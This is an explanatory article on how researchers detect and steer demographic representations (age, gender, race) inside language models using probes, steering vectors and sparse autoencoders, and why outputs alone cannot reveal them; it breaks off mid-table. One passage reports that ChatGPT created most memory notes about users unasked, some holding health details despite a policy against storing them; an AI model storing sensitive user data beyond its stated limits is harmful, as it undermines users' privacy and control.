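# How to study demographic representations in closed language models without access to their weights

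## What it means for a model to represent someone's demographics

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, and then trains it further to answer as an assistant. Users reveal a good deal about themselves as they type, through things like their dialect, first name, hobbies or complaints about a sore knee. Researchers call these hints *demographic cues*, and in several models they have found traces of the cues that let them infer a user's likely gender, race, age or class.

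Those experiments need an *open model*, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release those models' weights. Outsiders can use these *closed models* only through the developer's app or programming interface, so they have to infer what is inside a model from its outputs. How much they can establish this way depends on the claim, and a remark like "it knows I'm a woman" can express at least four different claims.

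### From a sentence to an answer

Ruth, an invented user, is a 68-year-old retired electrical engineer. She types, "My grandson says my laptop is too slow. Which one should I buy?" A human reader would probably guess her age but not her profession.

The program cuts her message into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a list of numbers that it learned in training. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Every layer adds to each list twice. A component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list at "one" can come to carry something of "laptop" and of "grandson". A feed-forward network then works on each list separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has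 this in one line, here in simpler notation:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

The symbol hₗ stands for the list at one token after layer l, aₗ for what attention adds and fₗ for what the feed-forward network adds. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what an early layer added. The lists hₗ are the *activations*. They are computed for this one message, whereas the weights are the same for every user.

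After the last layer, the program multiplies the list at the final token by a learned matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "light", with a score of 2, and "fast", with a score of 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, Ruth could ask twice and get two different laptop recommendations for reasons unrelated to her. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains these steps in full.

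Ruth sees the text she typed and the model's reply. She cannot see the layers, activations or scores, though some programming interfaces return probabilities for the few most likely tokens. She also cannot see the whole input, because the product puts its own instructions, and sometimes notes about her, before her message. Someone who runs Llama 3 8B on their own machine can record the activations at every layer and change them partway through the computation.

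When researchers write that a model *represents* Ruth's age, they mean that some pattern in its activations carries that information. In the weaker sense, the activations for messages from older and younger people differ regularly enough for a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. In the stronger sense, the model also uses the pattern, so altering it (steering) alters the answer. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) point out in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* that a probe shows the information can be decoded but leaves open whether it drives the output. Neither sense requires the word "old" to appear anywhere in the model, since the researchers supply that label.

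### Four claims that people run together

| Claim | What it means | In Ruth's case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The model has learned a link between a group and a trait, whoever the user is | Older people go with trouble using computers | Weights |
| User inference | The model treats the person in this chat as a member of a group | This user is over 60 | Activations during the chat |
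| Written record | The product stores text about the user | "User has a grandson and wants a new laptop" | The developer's storage, then the input of later chats |
| Effect on the answer | The reply differs because of the demographic cue | The reply recommends a simple machine with large keys | Output text |

In Ruth's case all four might occur in a row and end in bad advice for an engineer. They also come apart.

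A model can associate a demographic group with a trait even when there is no user. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) draws on the Implicit Association Test from social psychology, which measures how strongly people link a group with an evaluation by timing their reactions to pairs of concepts. The paper found stereotyped associations even in a model that looked unbiased on existing benchmarks. A model could associate age with trouble using computers and never apply that association to Ruth, if nothing in her message led it to infer that she is an older person.

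*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the "user model" as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during an interaction. The user is a particular role in the chat and may not have written all the text in it. If Ruth's grandson pastes her message into his own conversation and asks for help replying, any guess about age based on her message should apply to her, not to him. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on models that guess the traits of essay writers when asked, acknowledges that its experiments largely ignored this distinction, and expects chat training to teach models a special role for the current user.

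A model can infer a user's demographics but rarely state them when asked directly. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks three open models for advice on food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these users mention items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup, but never state their own group. After six rounds with stereotypically Asian items, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?" or an equivalent question, none of the models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more of the inference. For example, when asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture, Llama included Korean street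 food and K-pop.

Before reading the activations, Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the same phrase with another attribute. Their result therefore shows what the model represents once the text raises the question. It is less clear whether the model would have inferred the user's race unprompted when asked for something like a soup recommendation.

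Speech models can detect a demographic trait without using it much in their answers. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that they generally classify a speaker's gender reliably, but their answers largely follow the defaults of the underlying text model and make limited use of cues in the voice. Speech can also change a model's answers without the model correctly inferring the speaker's age. The models were worse at identifying age, and hearing speech pushed their answers towards those suited to a child, whatever the speaker's actual age.

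Yan and colleagues measured how demographic cues affect film recommendations from five open models. They wrote matched dialogues that differed only in whether the user gave cues, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or using teenage slang, and ended each with a request for five films. They tested nine kinds of cue in each model, and the recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 cases. Cues that the user was Black or a child caused significant shifts in all five models, while cues that the user was White did so in none. Larger changes in the activations went with larger shifts in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

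The models may have inferred the users' race, but a change in the answer does not establish that a model has inferred anything about the user. Mentioning Kwanzaa can change both a film list and the model's activations simply because the conversation has touched on the holiday. Ruth might get a laptop with a good camera because "grandson" is associated with video calls, without the model having placed her in any age group.

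### The notes ChatGPT keeps

ChatGPT keeps notes about its users, but these notes don't necessarily show what the model infers about them. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained how the first version worked. Hidden instructions at the start of every chat described a tool named "bio". When the model wrote a message to that tool, the software saved the text and included it in the input of later chats.

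A stored note is therefore text, like the messages Ruth types. In a new chat, the program splits the note and her message into tokens and computes new activations from them, without using the activations from the chat that produced the note. Researchers can imitate a stored note by typing one into the prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) does this with a line at the top of the prompt that is marked as memory and contains the user's first name. If Ruth reads a note that gives her name, she learns one piece of the input, but not what pattern of activations the name produces in the layers. Deleting the note doesn't change the associations in the weights.

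Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied such notes in the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their histories under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and then donated them. The researchers searched the histories for messages from the bio tool and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a request from the user, and ChatGPT created the rest unasked.

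The 96% figure is probably a little too high. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory", which misses requests worded differently. Many of the donors wrote mainly in languages other than English, so a list of English terms would miss their requests too. Even so, the search would have to miss a great many requests to lower the figure much.

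Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the donors' own chats, to classify the entries. It found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28% of them and psychological content, mostly wishes and goals, in 52%. About 7% fell into the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asked. These shares are approximate because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on the personal-data labels only 74% of the time.

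Most of the notes seem to repeat what users said. On average, 84% of an entry's text overlapped with what the user had written or with earlier entries. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". A model can thus save a note with almost no inference, and it can also represent something in its activations without writing it down. The newspaper Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* points out that the study examined saved entries and did not show that ChatGPT maintains a hidden running assessment of each user.

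OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025, that draws on past chats without waiting for a cue to save something. Willison reported that the 2025 version inserted a detailed summary of earlier conversations whenever a new chat began. The newest version started rolling out in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it replaces the list of facts with a prose profile sorted by topics such as work and hobbies. The memory is still text, but users see less of it than before. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary shown to users omits some details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

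### Why people want to know, and which groups they mean

One motive for studying these representations is privacy. People may not want a program to infer their ethnicity from their shopping questions, no matter who sees the result. *DAIQ* (2025) adds that once a model writes an inferred attribute in its output, other software can log it and build a profile that the user can't inspect or correct.

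Models can also treat users unequally when the users haven't stated their group. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence that a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it took to be men than to those it took to be women. Yan and colleagues review earlier work in which dialect features alone led models to give harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and suggest less prestigious jobs.

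For closed models, the most relevant reason to study these representations is that a model may pass a bias test and still represent the stereotype internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tested for this in three small open models. It located a direction in the activations that separates statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from those of a beginner, and measured how far a message lay along it when only the user's stated gender, race or income changed. This internal score changed with these attributes, but the reading level of the answers mostly did not, except with income. When the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, under names that signalled gender and race, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, although adding the expertise direction to the activations did change whom the models hired.

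This is good evidence that a model's internal representations and its outputs can diverge, but weaker evidence about any particular stereotype. The differences between groups had no consistent direction. The smaller Gemma model scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. A caption beside the main comparison reports no significant differences by gender or race, which seems inconsistent with the text. A hiring test on 111 résumés could also miss a small but real gap.

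These studies all compare demographic groups, which are defined by social convention. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the federal categories for race and ethnicity, calls them "socio-political constructs" in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) and says they are not meant to be biological or genetic definitions. Researchers usually use fewer groups. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 151 dealt with gender and 57 with race or ethnicity, with researchers often treating race and ethnicity as the same thing. Yan and colleagues used three races and two genders. Neplenbroek and colleagues used four races and three genders, but could find no stereotyped hobbies or foods for non-binary people, so they left that group out of part of the experiment.

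The choice of groups limits what a finding can mean. A probe with four race labels and a fifth for "no information" will assign a user of mixed Black and Asian descent to one of the five, so its output reflects the researchers' list as well as the model. The same is true of a black-box test that compares only typically Black and typically White names.

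## Reading and changing demographic attributes inside open models

Researchers who have a model's weights usually look for demographic attributes by training a probe to predict the attribute from the activations, testing it on new text, and then altering the activations to see whether the model's answers change. The results need careful interpretation because even a very accurate probe can reveal little about the model.

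### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3 8B represents a user's age. She starts with a few thousand conversations from users whose ages she knows. She runs each one through the model and saves the activations at one token, usually the last, after one of the layers. This gives her a list of 4,096 numbers for each conversation, which she labels, say, 1 if the user is over 64 and 0 otherwise.

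The probe is usually a logistic classifier, which turns the list h into a probability p:

p = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and b, and passes the total through σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives an 88% probability that the user is over 64, a total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. If an attribute has several groups, researchers often train one probe for each group.

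A probe with 4,096 weights can memorise its training conversations, so the researcher scores it on conversations it wasn't trained on. A high score means that age is *decodable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can predict it. This is representation in the weaker sense, since the model's later layers may not use the information.

### How steering works

To find out whether the model uses the pattern, the researcher changes it partway through the computation:

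h′ = h + αv

A researcher can change a model's internal activation h to h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction she associates with older users and α sets the strength of the change. Later layers then use h′ instead of h, while the weights and the user's message stay the same. If the model recommends a different laptop as a result, something along v affects its answer.

The simplest way to get v is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations over all conversations with older users and subtracts the average over all conversations with younger users. If each list of activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for older users and (3, 2) for younger ones, v would be (2, 0).

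The probe's weights θ may be the best direction for reading an attribute, but they are often a poor choice of v for changing it. Imagine that the first number in the list rises with the user's age and with how technical the topic is, while the second rises only with how technical the topic is. A good probe will subtract the second number from the first to cancel out the topic and leave the age. Steering along θ would raise the first number and lower the second, which would also disturb what the model represents about the topic. The difference of means avoids this because the second number is the same on average for both age groups.

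In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the best directions for probing and steering in three open models. They tested directions ranging from a near-optimal probe to the difference of means, and scaled the steering so that each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for probing. Their concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not carry over exactly to age or race.

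Matching the side effects matters because almost any large enough steering vector will change a model's output. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steering changed a model's multiple-choice answers about its user, such as whether the user was male or female. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary difference-of-means vector changed 21% of the answers and a random vector of the same size changed 13%. In Qwen3 8B, the random vector changed 27%. A steering result is therefore hard to interpret without a random control.

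Holmov and colleagues got much stronger steering by learning where in the activations to write. They trained one small matrix to compress the activations into 128 numbers and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model, which never saw the conversation. They continued training until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first. Steering through these matrices changed 78% of Llama's answers about the target attribute, but also 37% of its answers about the other twelve. Some of these side effects may come from the model's own associations, since a model that links gender with income will revise both together. Either way, a researcher who steers gender and sees a different salary recommendation can't be sure that gender alone caused the difference.

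Researchers can also vary the strength of a steering vector to see whether the model's answers change steadily with it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applied gender and race vectors to decision tasks at eleven strengths from −1 to 1. The race vector came from first-person sentences in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, so it probably mixes race with dialect. The same problem arises whenever one cue represents a whole group.

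### The dashboard study

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied this whole procedure to users' demographics. They studied four attributes in Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open chat model from Meta: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find suitable real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations with invented users. They told the models to make each conversation reflect the user's assigned attribute, such as being male. As a check, they had GPT-4 guess the users' attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned gender in 93% of cases and the assigned age group in 88%.

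Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For the *reading probes*, they added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, after the user's last message and took the activations at the final token. These probes were right for 94% to 98% of held-out conversations. For the *control probes*, they took the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 91% to 96%.

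They then steered the model with the probes' weights while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, GPT-4 was given two answers steered towards opposite groups and had to match each answer to its group. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93% of the questions on gender, 97% on socioeconomic status, and 100% on age and education. With the reading probes, it was correct for 80% to 93%, even though those probes predicted the attributes better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on activations that the model was about to use for a wide range of requests.

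Steering changed a factual claim as well as the tone in Llama 2's answers about flights to Hawaii. The original answer included both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered the model towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that no direct flights were available.

The study then added the probes to a working chat window. A panel beside the conversation showed the model's current estimates of the four attributes, and users could correct them and have the model rewrite its answer. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, valued seeing the estimates and used them to find biased behaviour.

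The steering results are good evidence that the model contains directions that change its answers in the expected way, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in ordinary chats. Chen and colleagues picked questions whose answers could plausibly depend on the attribute, and steered strongly at ten consecutive layers. A typical user's message may shift the activations much less.

### How much the words alone give away

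A probe reads a model's activations, which are computed from the text. If an invented user mentions her prom dress, any classifier that can spot the word "dress" will guess her gender, with or without access to a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a simple method can reach from a limited description of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. Only a score in the gap between them, called the *headroom*, suggests that the model has added something.

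For the dashboard study, Garg set the floor with a classifier that counts single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in the conversation. It uses no language model at all. These are the accuracies:

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Word-counting classifier (floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
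| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All the reading probes fall within the floor's margin of error, and all the control probes fall below the floor. The classifier did almost as well when it saw only the invented users' messages (0.91 for gender), so most of the clues are in those messages.

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is its distance above the floor, divided by the distance from floor to ceiling. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these conversations and set it to 1. For gender, this gives:

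(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Garg reports 0.27, calculated from the unrounded figures, so the probe recovered about a quarter of what the word counts had missed. This amounts to only about 10 extra conversations out of the 480 in the test set. The floor's 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and the share would be 45% at the lower end and zero at the upper end. The ceiling is uncertain too, because some of the conversations may not reveal the user's gender to any reader. If the true ceiling were 0.96, the share would rise to 50%. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share. Garg therefore gives more weight to the plain comparison of accuracies than to the share.

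Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. The floor weakens that argument. Deeper layers may just rearrange the clues in the wording so a linear classifier can extract them more easily.

The word counts partly captured how GPT-3.5 writes men and women. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy on gender fell from 0.92 to 0.76. A probe trained on the same conversations could also learn GPT-3.5's quirks.

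Some probes pass Garg's test. Probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones scored 0.97 on a different kind of statement, where a text classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance. The dashboard probes do badly on the test because their conversations were written to reveal the attribute. Garg points out that such conversations can neither establish nor rule out that Llama 2 represents its users' demographics. The reanalysis also doesn't affect the steering results, because it doesn't test whether the model uses a pattern.

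The same caution applies to the near-perfect probe score in *Reading Between the Prompts*, since predictions made from a list of the foods and hobbies in the paper's artificial conversations might be nearly as accurate.

### Probes on real conversations

Probes can be trained on conversations that real people had for their own reasons. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) does this at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It uses 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, and 26,521 from a second dataset with participants in India and the United States. The participants reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, education and other attributes.

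The probes usually did better than guessing at random or always naming the largest group, but only slightly, and only in some of the later layers. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed members of a group and false alarms. The best scores were around 40 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, which makes sense because it shows in the writing.

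The probes may have been weak because the models represent little about their users, or because the conversations contained little information about them. In the second dataset, participants began about three quarters of the conversations with an opening the researchers had prepared, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, which reveals little about the user. In Garg's terms, the ceiling was probably low. In the dashboard study, the floor was almost as high as the ceiling, so both studies left little room for a probe to show anything.

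Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested the models' answers by adding questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Chats about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and chats about tight budgets or job hunting led to lower ones.

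When two PRISM users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same group and $1,508 if they didn't. When they had discussed different topics, the gaps were $1,677 and $1,681. A difference in topic therefore mattered several times more than a difference in group.

A model can still treat groups differently without inferring anyone's group. Younger PRISM users talked about job hunting more often, and that topic lowered the salary recommendations, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower ones. An audit that looked only for an "age" pattern in the activations would miss this.

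Holmov and colleagues found a similar gap between artificial and natural text. They followed the usual design, putting an explicit cue about the user at the start of a task and training probes on the resulting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.99 on more text of the same kind and 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 on real conversations and 0.72 on the artificial text. In the other two models, probes trained on artificial text also did worse on real conversations.

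Unlike the scores in the PRISM study, these scores measure how well a probe predicts the model's own answers about a user. Holmov and colleagues did not know who the users in their real conversations were, so they took the labels from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about them. A score of 0.70 means that the probe can often predict those answers, but the answers may be wrong. If the model answers "male" for most people, the probe would still score well by predicting "male". The model may also form a guess about the user only when someone asks.

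### When a weak score tells you nothing

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out how far a probe's score should fall when only some texts contain a clue. They measure probes by the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text from one group than to a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. They assume that a share q of the texts carries an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", and that the rest carry no information about the group. The best possible AUC is then:

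q² Φ(s/√2) + 2q(1 − q) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − q)²/2

The number s is the distance between the two groups' marked texts in the activations, relative to their spread. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which approaches 1 as its input grows. The formula comes from considering one text drawn from each group. With probability q², both carry a marker and the probe can tell them apart easily. With probability 2q(1 − q), only one does, and telling them apart is harder but still possible. With probability (1 − q)², neither does, and the probe is right half the time by chance.

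Explicit markers make s so large that both Φ terms are almost 1. If 30% of the texts carry a marker, the best possible AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Hai and Li tested the formula on six open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 7B, with markers of gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000. When only 30% of the sentences in each set of 300 contained one, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same in both tests, so neither result measures how much information about gender a model encodes.

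More complicated classifiers didn't help. The unmarked sentences contain no demographic information to detect, and Hai and Li's nonlinear probes usually scored lower than their linear ones on the real models.

The theory also shows when an auditor should not draw a conclusion. Even with obvious markers, the best probe can't reliably beat chance on n texts if the share of marked texts is below roughly 1.645/√(3n), which is about 5.5% for 300 texts and 9.5% for 100. A probe that has to learn from limited data needs a larger share. Below the threshold, a probe would score near 0.5 on both a biased model and an unbiased one, and Hai and Li argue that the auditor should report the test as "underpowered" rather than the model as unbiased. Audits of real conversations are likely to run into this problem because most people rarely state their race or age in a chat.

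Hai and Li tested the weakest assumption, that unmarked text carries no information. They trained a gender probe only on sentences with explicit gender markers, then ran it on sentences that mentioned an occupation but no gender. It separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model, so it had picked up an association between occupation and gender as well as the markers. A "gender" probe may therefore score a man who writes about his nursing shifts as a woman, and that score doesn't show whether the model itself has inferred that he is a woman.

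### Race cues, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds one direction for each label the researcher chose. Some studies look at smaller parts of the model to see what each direction consists of.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes to detect race and ethnicity in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, from American, French and Chinese companies respectively. One of their datasets contained sentences from hospital notes. Some named the patient's race directly, and others only implied it, for example by recording that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. To interpret each probe, they multiplied its direction by the matrix the model uses to score its next token and looked at the highest-scoring words. For probes trained on direct mentions, these were words like "Asian" and "African". For probes trained on indirect mentions, they were countries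 and regions, such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for Black patients and "Russia" for White patients, because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in the data. So two probes with the same label, "White", had learned different associations.

They then looked for individual *neurons*, units in the feed-forward networks, whose output pointed in the same direction as the probes, and asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect notes. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing its neurons for direct mentions produced the correct label in around 80% of the cases it had previously got wrong. Reversing its neurons for indirect Asian cues helped less, even though they had been active throughout, so high activity was a poor guide to which neurons the answer depended on.

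Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct neurons are closely tied to producing race labels as words. If so, reversing them may mainly stop the model from writing "Asian" and might do little to change a treatment recommendation that never names a race. The study didn't test this. Its results for the other two models rest on only 36 errors for Qwen and 21 for Mistral. The notes describe patients, so the results show how the models handle race in a text, not what they infer about a user.

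Another way into the activations is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d, which researchers call features, are the same for every text, but the amounts f vary. Training forces most of the amounts to be zero, so any one text uses only a handful of features. Researchers describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One might respond to formal titles and another to complaints about joints. Unlike a probe, which can find only the attributes in its labels, an autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for.

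Researchers still have to decide which features count as demographic. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a language model for this, instructing it to select only features with strong and explicit links to gender, such as pronouns, gendered names and titles. This avoids false positives, but it also excludes the weak cues, like hobbies, that matter most when users haven't stated their gender.

Autoencoders can also miss an attribute that the model uses, so an auditor who relies on them alone can wrongly clear a model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found through steering that information about race affected mortgage decisions. It then searched ready-made autoencoders at four layers of a Gemma model for features that responded differently to Black applicants, holding credit score, income, loan amount and other relevant factors constant, and found none. The model may spread race over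 many features, none of which stands out by itself, or these autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too limited.

Researchers can also find the neurons that lead a model from a cue to a guess. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gave a model a user's description of their gym habits, including a liking for heavy weights, and had it fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style information box. This let the researchers trace which neurons contributed to the answer "Male". Some of these neurons simply respond to the word "gender" in the box. The experiment shows how a model gets from gym habits to a gender when it has to name one, but the model may never name one in a chat about exercise.

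### What full access can settle

Suppose a probe on Llama 3 8B classifies Ruth as older based on her message. If the probe beats a word-counting classifier on real conversations, the researcher can say that the model adds information beyond the word counts. The researcher can then subtract the age direction from the model's activations on Ruth's message. If the model now recommends a powerful laptop instead of a simple one, and random vectors of the same size don't have this effect, the researcher can say that the age direction influenced the answer. Studying the model's text alone can't support this causal claim as directly.

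She would still not know whether the direction represents "this user is old" or something else, such as "this conversation mentions a grandson". She could test this by changing the message to "My neighbour's grandson says my laptop is too slow", which reveals almost nothing about the user's age. If the probe's score stays high, the direction probably tracks the word "grandson" rather than the user's age. But she can only test the alternatives she thinks of, and there may be others. For example, the direction might represent that Ruth is asking for help with a computer.

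There is also no record of what the model "believes" about Ruth to check the probe against. The researcher can compare the probe's reading with Ruth's true age, but the model may have got her age wrong. She can also compare it with the model's answer when asked, but that answer may differ from whatever guides the laptop recommendation. Steering is the best of the three tests because it measures the effect on the recommendation itself, but it does so by changing the activations artificially, and the change may be larger than any that Ruth's own words produce.

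Failing to find the attribute is even less conclusive. The pattern might be at another layer, spread over many features, or too rare in the test conversations for a probe to detect. So a researcher with access to all the weights can show that a particular direction changes a particular kind of answer, but would find it much harder to show that the model has no representation of age.

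## Why answers alone do not settle what is inside

Someone outside OpenAI cannot train a probe on ChatGPT's activations or steer them. They can send Ruth's message, read the reply, change a word and read the new reply. Even after thousands of such comparisons, they may be unable to say whether the model represents Ruth's age. The argument has three premises:

1. A claim that a model represents a user's age is a claim about its activations, which the program computes after reading the message and before writing the reply.
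2. Black-box access, which means sending text and reading the text that comes back, shows the message and the reply but not the activations.
3. Two models can compute different activations and still give the same replies to every message.

If all three are true, a model's replies alone can't establish what it represents, because a model without those representations could give the same replies.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that different activations can lead to the same replies, since the other premises follow from the definitions. This is easy to arrange in neural networks. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the simple example of swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, which changes the weights but not the network's function.

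That swap only reorders the neurons, but it is also possible to add something new. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes adding two neurons that compute the same quantity, one adding it to the layer's output and the other subtracting it. The network then computes something extra, such as the user's gender, that no input can reveal. If the subtracting neuron sat a few layers later, a probe could also find the gender in the activations between the two. The replies would stay the same as long as no other part of the network used it in those layers.

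### Three models that recommend salaries

Suppose three very simple models answer the question "What salary should I ask for as a data analyst?" The user may add a sentence about herself. Let g be a model's estimate of the probability that the user is a woman, and let n be 1 if the message contains the word "nurse" and 0 otherwise.

- Model A computes g and ignores it: salary = 70,000 + 0 × g
- Model B never computes g: salary = 70,000
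- Model C reacts to the word "nurse" and has no gender variable: salary = 70,000 − 2,000 × n

Models A and B recommend $70,000 to everyone, so no prompt can tell them apart. A probe could, because g is in A's activations but not in B's. Steering g would show that it has no effect on the salary A recommends. A therefore represents gender in the weaker sense but doesn't use it.

Even if g has no effect on A's answers, the privacy objection to inferring a user's gender still applies, and a developer who later fine-tuned A might end up with a version that uses g. The variable doesn't matter for salary advice, however, and if A used it for anything else, such as suggesting hobbies, a prompt about hobbies would tell A apart from B.

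In real language models, the line between A and B is less sharp. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a proof that, for almost any choice of weights, a language model turns different prompts into different activations. The activations for "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" will therefore differ, and some function of them, perhaps a very complicated one, recovers the gender. This is an even weaker sense of "represents" than the one a probe tests, because a probe can use only weighted sums of the activations. Unlike B, A has a single number that rises whether the user gives her name, her gender or her old job.

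Model C is easy to tell from A and B, because "I used to be a nurse" lowers its recommendation to $68,000. The harder question is what this drop means. Most nurses are women, so a researcher might conclude that the model infers the user's gender and recommends less to women. To see how she could check, compare C with a fourth model, D, that really does this:

salary = 70,000 − 8,000 × (g − 0.5)

With no cue about the user, g is 0.5 and D recommends $70,000. Suppose the three cues below raise g to 0.75, 0.9 and 1.

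| What the user adds | g in A and D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| "I used to be a nurse" | 0.75 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $68,000 | $68,000 |
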